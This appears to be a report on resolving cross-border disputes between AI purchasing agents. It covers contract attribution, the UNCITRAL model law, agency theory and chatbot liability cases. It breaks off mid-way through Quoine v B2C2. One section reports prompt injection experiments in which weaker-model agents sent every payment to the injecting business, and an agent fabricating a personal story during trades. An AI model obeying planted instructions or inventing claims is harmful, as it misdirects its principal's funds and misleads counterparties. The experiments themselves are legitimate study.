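# Resolving disputes between autonomous AI agents transacting across borders

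## What do AI agents trade across borders, and what goes wrong?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and can choose and carry out steps, including purchases, without a person approving each one. Companies and consumers have begun to let these agents look for suppliers, negotiate, accept terms and pay. Sometimes the buyer and seller are in different countries, with an agent acting for each. When such a deal goes wrong, someone has to decide whom it binds, what happened and who pays, and that decision has to take effect abroad.

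The core of such an agent is a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot. Developers wrap it in two layers of more ordinary software, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold and the harness. The scaffold supplies tools, which for a purchasing agent would include some means of payment. The harness carries out each step the model plans and feeds back the result, which the model uses to plan the next step. An older reordering script has no such loop and buys the same screws whenever stock runs low. An agent may pick a supplier unknown to the company, exchange messages with it, and agree to terms that nobody at the company has read.

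An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent or the model inside it, and is usually neither the buyer nor the seller. Nobody can sue an agent, because it is not a legal person, so a dispute always ends up between principals, or between a principal and a provider. When both sides use agents, a transaction can easily involve four companies in four countries.

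### One purchase, from search to delivery

From here on, this report uses an invented deal as its example. A German manufacturer needs photographs of machine parts, each labelled with the defect it shows, to train inspection software. Its purchasing agent buys a set from the selling agent of a supplier in Singapore.

The purchase starts when the German agent searches for sellers and reads what they offer. Mastercard describes one commercial service for this, Agent Connect, through which agents can look up a merchant's products and availability, then confirm the final price, taxes and shipping, and then pay.

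Next, the agents negotiate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which two agents do this by sending each other free text. When the seller's agent is ready, it sends an order proposal, a structured message that lists items, quantities and prices. The buyer's agent accepts by sending a payment that includes the proposal's identification number.

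So in that design, one message both accepts the offer and makes the payment. The proposal has no field for terms such as a refund policy, so they would have to be stated in the chat or on a web page. Suppose that, in the example, the Singapore agent mentions in passing that sales are final, and the German agent then pays.

The agent may pay by card or through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) describes an x402 payment step by step. The agent requests a file or a service, and the seller's server returns a long-unused web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"), with a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a transfer, typically of USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. A go-between called a facilitator verifies the transfer on a blockchain, and the server releases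 the goods, all within seconds. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, points out that this sequence has no place for a confirmation step or a review queue.

The files arrive by download. Some days later, an engineer in Germany opens them and becomes the first person to look at any part of the transaction. The manufacturer then complains that a third of the labels are wrong and that its agent never had authority to accept a no-refund term.

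The deal has three versions: a $40 trial batch, a $900 modest set and a $90,000 full training collection. If the manufacturer wants a refund only for the bad labels, it is claiming about $13, $300 or $30,000. It might fairly ask for all its money back, since a training set with a third of its labels wrong may be worth nothing. The complaints are the same in each version, but the amount anyone can sensibly spend on settling them depends on the size of the deal.

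### What agents buy in late 2026

The term "agentic commerce" covers two different kinds of trade. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which presents research with the data firm Artemis, separates purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from tiny payments between pieces of software, such as a fee for a single database query.

The first trade is still small. In September 2026, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported Ryan McInerney's view that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet let it control the payment. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that by late October he was telling investors that agentic commerce had arrived but would remain "very small" next to Visa's business over the coming year. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial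 year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Mastercard has cited an estimate that agents mediate 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions by number and 0.2% by value.

Mastercard's head of product is more excited. He told Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, that mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse had brought "a bit of a turning point". In one Mastercard demonstration, a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to run an advertising campaign, and the agent uses it to buy images, music and a script. This is similar in kind to the German purchase, and its size falls between those of the two smaller versions. Both card networks sell services for agents and have good reason to talk up the market, so McInerney's caution is more believable than Mastercard's excitement.

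The second trade is publicly recorded because x402 payments settle on blockchains. Like Visa and Hodge, the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis has counted these payments, and its totals appear in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports another count, from a study of Base, the Coinbase-backed blockchain where much of this trade happens.

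| Count | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, to 21 April 2026, without identified test and sham activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| FintecDaily, from Chainalysis, to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million | about 30 cents |
| Hodge, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| EconoTimes, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |

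The averages are calculated from the totals, and a few larger payments pull them up. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports from the Chainalysis study that more than 87% of payments on Base were for less than ten cents. Developers give their agents an allowance, and the agents spend it on computing power, live web data and tools that check code. According to FintecDaily, the largest category is the use of other AI models, followed by data and search services.

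Even these totals overstate agents' trade, because any script can make an x402 payment and leave the same record as an agent. Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents, depending on how strict the test was, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million worldwide over sixteen months. The test identifies agents by their varying payment amounts, so it would miss an agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day, and Hodge concedes that the result may be too low. By contrast, International Business Times cites a Coinbase figure of more than 160 million agentic payments on Base in June alone. That is more than Chainalysis counted there in the protocol's whole history, so the two companies must be counting different things.

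Forecasts are on a different scale. The law firm Linklaters cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that agents will "orchestrate" up to $5 trillion in revenue worldwide by 2030. That seems to be a looser measure than the money agents pay. Hobart-Williams notes that other analysts expect a tiny fraction of that amount.

None of these figures separates cross-border deals from domestic ones, so they don't show how many transactions resemble the German one. Disputes seem likely to come from the rarer, larger deals, since most live agent payments are about three cents and a person won't pursue a bad query at that price. Among the larger deals, Visa expects payments between businesses, especially invoices, to catch on early.

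### How agents behave when they deal with each other

The simulated market from Bansal and colleagues, a team mostly at Microsoft, is useful here because the researchers knew the right answer to every purchase. In the larger version 100 fictional customers faced 300 fictional businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had a request for one to three items plus one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and had to find the cheapest business that met all of it. Bansal and colleagues scored the outcome as

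utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. An agent that bought almost the right thing therefore lost the whole price. That sounds harsh, but it is roughly the position of a buyer under a no-refund term. The market had no refunds at all; the researchers mention them as an action somebody could add later.

The better models came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred lowered customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

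The most striking error was that agents picked the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never picked the third. An agent that did this would accept the Singapore supplier's opening offer, including its no-refund term, even if a better offer would arrive seconds later.

The researchers also let businesses cheat. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and others used prompt injection, planting text that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection.

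All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The stronger ones already resisted most of the tricks, so the manipulation results probably overstate how vulnerable a good late-2026 model would be, though not every buyer will use a good model. The first-offer habit is harder to dismiss, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it as strongly as any model tested.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had its model Claude interview them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then did all the trading on the office chat system, and no human could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair, with an average score almost exactly in the middle of a seven-point scale.

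Anthropic also ran three parallel markets that did not count, and in two of them it randomly gave people either its strongest model of the time, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with the weaker agent did not notice and rated their deals just as fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the bundle that Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

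The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and had little reason to cheat or complain. Some losses would never become disputes. A principal whose agent sold too cheaply usually doesn't know it, and in most cases would have no claim even if it did, because a poor bargain is still binding.

Two odd incidents come closer to a real dispute. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved into a new home. Reid and colleagues list fabrication among the known weaknesses of language models, along with losing track of long tasks, sensitivity to small changes in wording, and misplaced confidence. The story about moving was harmless, but a selling agent with the same habit could quote an accuracy rate for image labels that nobody had measured.

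### Disputes over the record and disputes over performance

*AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a panel of people in the trade who worried about fraud, refunds, returns and purchases the customer never intended. One panellist imagined his agent buying an unwanted blazer from Gap, and said he would complain to Gap and expect his money back whatever the terms and conditions were. Linklaters describes a worse hypothetical case, in which one agent misreads a promotion and triggers many large orders from other agents based on a discount that does not exist.

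Most of these problems fall into two kinds of dispute. A dispute over the record is about what the parties agreed, authorised, sent or paid. The manufacturer's second complaint is of this kind, because it depends on whether the manufacturer's agent accepted the no-refund term and was allowed to. If the manufacturer had issued a mandate (a signed digital record of what its agent may do) and the messages survive, anyone can check the messages against the mandate. The snowboard dispute is also of this kind, and the record would probably favour the seller, since nobody had told the agent which snowboard its principal already had.

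A dispute over performance is about whether what was delivered was good enough, as with the wrong labels. Signatures will not settle whether a mark on a gear tooth is a crack or a scratch, or how many mistakes a buyer of a thousand labelled images should accept. Someone has to look at a sample and judge. Payment data is not much help either. The Base study found that settlement totals offer little evidence that sellers delivered any service at all, EconoTimes reports.

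Real disputes mix the two. If the selling agent promised 99% accuracy, the log proves that it made the promise, but only an inspection can show that the promise was false. In the German case, the order in which the questions are decided also matters. If the no-refund term stands, the supplier will argue that the labels are irrelevant. Deciding the fairly cheap question about messages and permissions first could therefore remove the need to decide the expensive one about image quality.

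### Where such a dispute can go, and whether any has been decided

National courts are the default forum for disputes. Arbitration is a binding private decision by someone the parties agreed would decide. Online dispute resolution (ODR) is negotiation, mediation or decision through an online system, which is often largely automated. A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment under the card network's rules after the buyer disputes it. Escrow is money that a third party or a program holds until agreed conditions are met. Visa observes that card networks designed chargebacks for human buyers and one identifiable order. When agents pay other agents in chains, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong.

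It is hard to establish whether anyone has yet decided a cross-border case in which both sides used agents. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, an April 2026 article from the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR), treats such rulings as still to come and names none. Visa's article also names none, and cautions that clear precedents may not exist yet. Neither article surveys court files, and arbitral awards and platform rulings often stay private, so a decided case could exist without either organisation knowing of it.

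Despite the lack of precedents, consumer protection statutes and other existing rules will apply to AI agents' transactions, as Linklaters points out, even if it is too early for coherent guidance on how. Anthropic therefore went too far when it wrote after its experiment that legal frameworks for agents that transact "simply don't exist yet". AAA-ICDR expects courts to apply doctrines that were not designed for autonomous agents, which is a fairly safe prediction because courts have no others to apply. It also expects the results to be costly and unpredictable, but that claim deserves some suspicion because AAA-ICDR sells an alternative to the courts.

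## Who is bound by a contract an AI agent makes?

The first question in most disputes is whom the contract binds, and the answer is fairly firm under existing legal doctrines. A contract that an AI agent makes binds its principal, even if the principal never knew of it. Contracts require agreement, but courts mostly judge agreement by what each side outwardly said and did. A company that uses software to make offers and payments has outwardly made them itself.

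Attribution is the legal step of treating an agent's action as the action of a particular person or company. It makes the German manufacturer the buyer of the labelled photographs. A manufacturer that loses on attribution can still win if the no-refund term never became part of the contract or if the law doesn't allow such a term.

### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the clearest rules on this point, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide that explains each article. A model law is a template for legislation and has no force until a country enacts it.

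Article 1 applies the law to any "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act without human review or intervention. The definition covers the old reordering script and also the AI agent, because it includes systems that may respond differently to the same input. A system that people supervise is still covered. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" so as not to imply that such systems have a will of their own.

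Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Nor may it deny effect to a single step, such as an offer or an acceptance, on that ground alone. The rule applies when two automated systems deal with each other, so the manufacturer cannot escape the contract just by showing that nobody read the agents' messages.

The words "sole ground" leave every other objection available. For example, if an earlier contract between the two companies required a human signature on orders above $10,000, the manufacturer could still rely on that requirement in the $90,000 version of the deal. Consumer protection laws and other mandatory rules also take priority over the model law.

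Article 7 deals with attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. It may be in a framework contract or in the rules of a platform both parties have joined. For instance, a platform's rules might provide that any order signed with a company's registered key counts as that company's order.

This works well for regular trading partners. Companies whose agents have just met will have no procedure unless a platform supplies one, although the European Law Institute's project *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* is intended to provide ready-made terms. The agents could try to agree on a procedure in the chat, but someone would first have to attribute that agreement to the companies.

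Where there is no agreed procedure, article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. The guide lists factors that may help to identify that person:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefited
- what kind of contract it was and what it was for
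- what is customary in the trade or between these parties

The user does not need to know about each step the system takes. In the example, most of the factors point to the manufacturer, which set the agent its task and wanted the photographs of gear teeth. Control is less clear, because the agent provider can change how the model behaves and the manufacturer can't. But the provider has no use for the photographs, so it would be strange to treat it as their buyer. It would be harder to decide who is bound if a marketplace ran a single assistant for both buyers and sellers.

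The user may also be acting for someone else. If an engineer set up the purchasing agent on his own initiative and gave it a company card, Article 7 might attribute the purchase to him. The ordinary law of agency, which the model law leaves in place, would then determine whether he bound his employer.

Under article 7(3), a principal cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the output. A principal who objects to the outcome has to rely on other rules, such as the law of mistake or the model law's optional article 8 on unexpected actions.

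UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software has acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. The drafters left the rule out, so judges will have to decide for themselves what a company "intended" or "knew" when its agent paid.

The model law does not cover the relationship between a principal and its agent provider. If the manufacturer has to honour a bad purchase, it may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but only under the contract between them or other law.

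Probably no country has yet made any of this law. UNCITRAL's table of countries that have adopted its texts had no column for this model law as of 1 September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026), though a country could have enacted it without reporting it. Adoption could take a long time. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce by 2024, but that text dates from 1996.

Commonwealth countries can also use the Model Law on Digital Trade as a template. The Commonwealth adopted it in September 2025 to help its 56 members update laws that still assume paper documents (Atkinson, 2026). Singapore could use it as a member, while Germany would have to adopt the UNCITRAL text directly or rely on its existing law.

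### The laws already in force

American states settled the basic question a generation ago. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, and New York has its own statute. Section 2 of UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. Despite the name, the Act's official comments describe the electronic agent as a tool.

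Section 14 provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or of "the resulting terms and agreements". This addresses the manufacturer's complaint more directly than article 5 does, because it mentions terms that nobody read. But it does not guarantee that the no-refund term applies, because it leaves the content of the contract to ordinary contract law.

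Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", which a party may prove in any manner, for instance by showing that a security procedure was reliable. This test seems circular when software acted, but the comments explain that a person's acts include those of its electronic agents, and that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

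UETA was written for programs that do only what they are programmed to do. But its comments also discuss programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and invite courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. This weakens any argument that UETA cannot apply to an AI agent because nobody in 1999 foresaw one.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is less help to a seller. In interstate and foreign commerce, it prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act has no test for attribution, so a seller still needs UETA or another source of law to show whom the contract binds.

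American law would govern the German purchase only if something connected the deal to it, such as platform rules choosing the law of an American state. The laws of Singapore and Germany are more likely to apply. Section 15 of Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act is close to article 5 of the model law and follows a 2005 UN convention on electronic communications, which Singapore has joined and Germany has not.

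Singapore also has the closest thing to a precedent for a contract between two machines. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), its Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made without human involvement, at about 250 times the market price. The programs followed fixed rules, so the court did not have to decide what happens when software generates its own wording.

Germany has no equivalent statute, but its Federal Court of Justice reached a similar position in 2012. A customer booking two seats on an airline's website typed "not yet known" as the second passenger's name. The system accepted the booking and charged him for both. The court held that the airline, not its computer, made the declarations, and that a message's meaning depends on how a reasonable person would understand it, not on how the software processes it. It therefore found no contract for the second seat.

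The same test would apply to the chat between the two agents, even though only a language model read the supplier's message. The question would be whether a reasonable buyer would take "sales are final" in that message as a condition of the sale or as a loose remark.

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a motorist took a ticket from an automatic barrier at an English car park. The Court of Appeal held that the owner could not rely on conditions that the motorist had no fair chance to learn of before the contract was complete. The supplier's term is more likely to be binding, since its agent sent it before the German agent paid. If the term had first appeared in the download folder, it would probably have come too late.

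Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that unharmonised national laws are an obstacle to using AI in cross-border trade. This seems too pessimistic on the basic question of who is bound, because all four legal systems would treat the manufacturer as the buyer. They begin to differ when the agent has gone beyond its instructions.

### Tool or legal agent?

The laws above mostly treat software as a tool. On this view, the German agent's acceptance is the manufacturer's own, just as a printed letter is the act of its sender. The manufacturer's private instructions to the software carry no more legal weight than its unstated intentions would.

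By contrast, a human agent, such as a purchasing manager, binds the company only if she has authority. She has *actual authority* if the company's words or conduct towards her lead her to reasonably believe that it wants her to make the contract. She has *apparent authority* if the company's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that she may make it. Her own assurance that she has permission is not enough, because the outsider's belief must be traceable to the company. If she has neither kind, the company can refuse the deal.

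The law of agency does not officially extend to programs. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, states that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal. It calls programs instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. An English judge took a similar view in *Software Solutions Partners v HM Customs and Excise* (2007), reasoning that only a person with a mind can be an agent in law.

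Some scholars would apply the agency rules anyway. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for this in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). This approach has become more attractive since then, because an AI agent's mandate looks a lot like a grant of authority, and the agent receives instructions in ordinary language, interprets them and sometimes oversteps them, much as an employee does.

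The no-refund term shows where the choice of theory matters.

| What the manufacturer did | The agent is a tool | The agent is a legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Told its agent to buy labelled photographs and did not mention refunds | The term binds the manufacturer | The term probably binds it, since authority to buy usually includes authority to accept ordinary terms |
| Privately told its agent never to give up refunds | The term binds it, unless it can rely on mistake or a similar rule | There is no actual authority, so the supplier must show apparent authority |
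| Let the supplier's agent read a mandate that ruled out no-refund terms | The acceptance is still its own, but it can argue that no reasonable seller would have read it as consent | The term does not bind it |

The second row is the most likely to cause disputes. The supplier would argue that by sending out an agent with the means to pay, the manufacturer signalled that the agent could accept normal terms. This argument should often succeed for the $40 batch. For a $90,000 collection, a court might think that a careful seller would have asked whether the agent had authority, especially if buyers of expensive training data normally get time to inspect it. Under the tool theory, the supplier would not need this argument, and the company that gave the instruction would bear the loss if its agent followed it badly.

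In the third row, the manufacturer has a straightforward way out of the contract under the agency theory, but under the tool theory it has to argue interpretation or mistake. The same side should usually win under either theory, but the agency route is shorter and cheaper. The agency theory also gives companies a reason to publish their agents' limits, since the other side cannot ignore a limit it can see.

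If the manufacturer shows that its agent had no authority to make this deal, however, it may have no contract at all. It cannot keep the purchase and reject only the no-refund term, because under the Restatement a principal who later approves an unauthorised deal must approve all of it. If the manufacturer knows of the term and keeps training its software on the correctly labelled photographs, it risks approving the term as well.

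The agency theory also leaves a supplier with nobody to sue if a court finds that the manufacturer's AI agent lacked authority. A human agent who exceeds her authority is normally liable to the outsider who trusted her, but an AI agent cannot be liable to anyone. This is a good reason for courts to prefer the tool theory when a principal did not disclose the limits it set on the agent.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

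The AI cases closest to the German purchase concern chatbots that gave someone false information. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. A linked page on the same website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

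Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

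Moffatt won on the basis of negligent misrepresentation rather than contract, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and he had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot's words had become a term of his ticket.

If the Singapore supplier's agent claimed that 99% of the labels were accurate, the reasoning in *Moffatt* would make it hard for the supplier to disown the claim. The buyer might find it harder than Moffatt did to prove reliance. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another, but a purchasing agent can read an entire site in seconds, so it might have to check. The decision has little bearing on whether the buyer is bound by its own agent's agreement, because Air Canada's chatbot did not agree to anything on anyone's behalf.

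Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since gone further, in its judgment of 12 May 2026 against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company (published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW). Aesthetify's chatbot had wrongly told a visitor that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers did not result from any human decision.

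The court called the chatbot a technical means that Aesthetify used to communicate with customers and could sufficiently control. As evidence of control, it cited the new instruction and keyword filter that the company had used to stop the false answers after the complaint. The court accepted that nobody could trace how the chatbot arrived at a particular answer, but this did not change its decision. The law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* summarizes the test as whether the company is responsible for the tool and can influence it enough.

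A manufacturer that writes its agent's instructions and sets its spending limit would probably meet that test. But the case concerned misleading advertising, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as a possible trend towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable for what their chatbots say. That slightly overstates *Moffatt*, where a lack of reasonable care was part of the claim.

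DLA Piper also points to AB 316, a 2025 California statute that prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still contest causation and foreseeability. Because the statute covers claims for harm, it would help a victim of false statements about the labels more than a seller trying to prove that a contract exists.

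The Hangzhou Internet Court in China seems at first to have decided the opposite. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and it described a campus inaccurately. When he objected, the app's replies repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. A later reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court rejected his claim.

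浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Chinese legal newspaper, gives the court's reasons for finding that the AI model's promise did not bind the app's provider. The court reasoned that AI is not a legal person and cannot serve as anyone's messenger, agent or representative. The provider had not used the model to set or convey its own intentions. Neither social expectations nor trade custom made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. The provider had also never indicated that it was willing to be bound by the model's output.

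The court also rejected the claim that the false information was itself a wrong. It applied a fault standard and found that the provider had displayed prominent warnings and used accepted techniques to improve accuracy, and that Liang had not proved any loss. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025 and reports that neither side appealed. The full judgment was not public when that article appeared, so these reasons come from summaries.

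This case differs from *Moffatt* mainly in the job each company gave its software. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to inform customers about its services. The Hangzhou provider offered a general tool for writing and finding information, and had not set it up to make promises about compensation. A supplier that sends out an agent to quote prices and close sales is using it to convey the supplier's intentions, so the court's second reason would not help that supplier, and the fourth probably wouldn't either.

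The ruling is more useful to an agent provider. If the German agent runs on a rented model, the Hangzhou reasoning suggests that the provider does not become a party to the purchase just because its model wrote the acceptance. But the same court would have held the provider to a stricter standard for illegal content. In LG München I (2026), which was also not about contracts, a regional court in Munich treated a search engine's AI summaries as the operator's own content and held the operator liable for false statements about companies.

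The court's point about custom may also soon be out of date. Few people in 2025 expected a chatbot to be able to commit its maker to a payment, but businesses that trade through agents every day will expect an agent's acceptance to be binding. A court that looks to custom will have to consider that expectation.

### Should an agent be a legal person with its own money?

Another solution would be to make the AI agent a party to the contract. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots responsible for damage they caused. The Parliament abandoned the idea in 2020, and EU law has no such status.

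The case for limiting liability to a balance held by the agent is stronger in trade than in many other areas. If each agent had to register and hold a balance, a seller could check it before dealing and collect from it without first finding out which company in which country had sent the agent. The principal would know its maximum loss, which might persuade cautious firms to use agents. It also seems harsh to make a small business pay without limit for conduct that neither it nor the agent's provider could have predicted.

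Roman law offers an old precedent for limited liability of this kind. A slave could trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and the master's liability for those deals was generally limited to its value. But a master who had authorised a particular deal was liable for all of it, and a modern principal has usually told its agent to buy something.

The main objection to making agents legal persons is that a judgment against an agent with no assets leaves the winner unpaid. Suppose the Singapore supplier's selling agent were a legal person, and the supplier emptied the agent's account every night. The manufacturer could prove that a third of the labels were wrong, win $30,000, and find $50 in the account. The supplier would keep the manufacturer's payment and have less reason to pay for a careful agent next time.

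Supporters of legal personality can answer that the law should require a minimum balance or insurance. This would protect the manufacturer if the minimum was high enough for a $90,000 sale, but the protection would come from the balance or insurance rather than from legal personality. A deposit or an insurance policy protects the buyer just as well when the supplier remains liable, and the buyer can then also pursue the supplier for any shortfall, a claim that legal personality would remove.

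Companies can already cap their liability by running their agents through a limited-liability subsidiary. The subsidiary is then the principal, and a wary seller can ask for a guarantee from the parent company or for payment in advance. Giving the agent legal personality would help most where nobody can identify the principal, as with an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet. Even then, a registration scheme could simply require the principal's name.

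## Who bears the loss when an agent errs, is tricked or delegates?

A principal is initially bound by its agent's contract, but it may be able to pass the loss on. It can sometimes undo the deal because the other side should have noticed a mistake. It may also have a claim against whoever tricked the agent, or against the company that supplied it. Often neither the principal nor the other party did anything obviously wrong, and the law has to choose which of them bears the loss.

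One way to allocate the loss is to place it on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, which gives them a reason to take the precaution next time. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Courts rarely apply this test explicitly in contract cases, but it is a good check on whether their rules make sense for AI agents.

### When an agent does something its principal did not expect

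An unexpected action is something an agent did that its principal could not reasonably have foreseen. The UN's model law attributes even these actions to the principal, but countries that want a special rule for them can enact its optional article 8. Under article 8, the other party cannot rely on the agent's action if both of these are true:

- the principal could not reasonably have expected the action
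- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the principal did not expect it

Suppose the German purchasing agent pays $225,000 for the $900 set of photographs, 250 times the market price. According to UNCITRAL's guide, a court would judge the manufacturer's expectations objectively, from factors such as the purpose of the contract and the customs of the trade. No reasonable buyer would expect to pay that price. If an employee of the supplier saw the order, the supplier's knowledge is easy to prove. If only software processed it, under the guide it is enough that a reasonable person in the supplier's situation would have known, and any seller knows roughly what its own product costs. The supplier could not then claim there was a contract.

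The principal has a much weaker case against the no-refund term, because Article 8 would cover absurd deals but not merely poor ones. Sellers of downloads often refuse refunds, so a careful buyer could have expected such a term. The supplier had no reason to suspect a problem unless it could see the agent's mandate.

The guide extends the article to programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, and to agents that work as designed but still produce something odd. It leaves the burden of proof to each country's ordinary rules, so the manufacturer would probably have to prove both points.

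The meaning of the supplier's "situation" is less clear when everyone at the supplier was asleep. A court could imagine a person watching the trade, or it could ask only what the real people knew when they set up the software. The judges disagreed about a very similar question in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker, constantly placing buy and sell orders so that customers had someone to trade with. A program set these orders using prices from other exchanges.

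B2C2, an English company, made markets on the same exchange. Its software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders already there. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, wanted it to keep running if there were too few orders, so he gave it a default selling price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its pricing program, which lost its outside data and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported this was switched off. The remaining orders ran down over the next six days. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's default price.

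The two customers bought about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market price, for about 3,092 bitcoin. One of them, Pulsar, had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine had posted a notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake.

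In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Under the more flexible rules of equity, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what a party knew or ought to have known, and neither B2C2 nor the customers knew the trades were happening.

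Four of the five judges held that the programmer's knowledge is what counts when a contract is made by deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The majority considered whether, at any time from writing the code until the trades took place, Boonen knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the default price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

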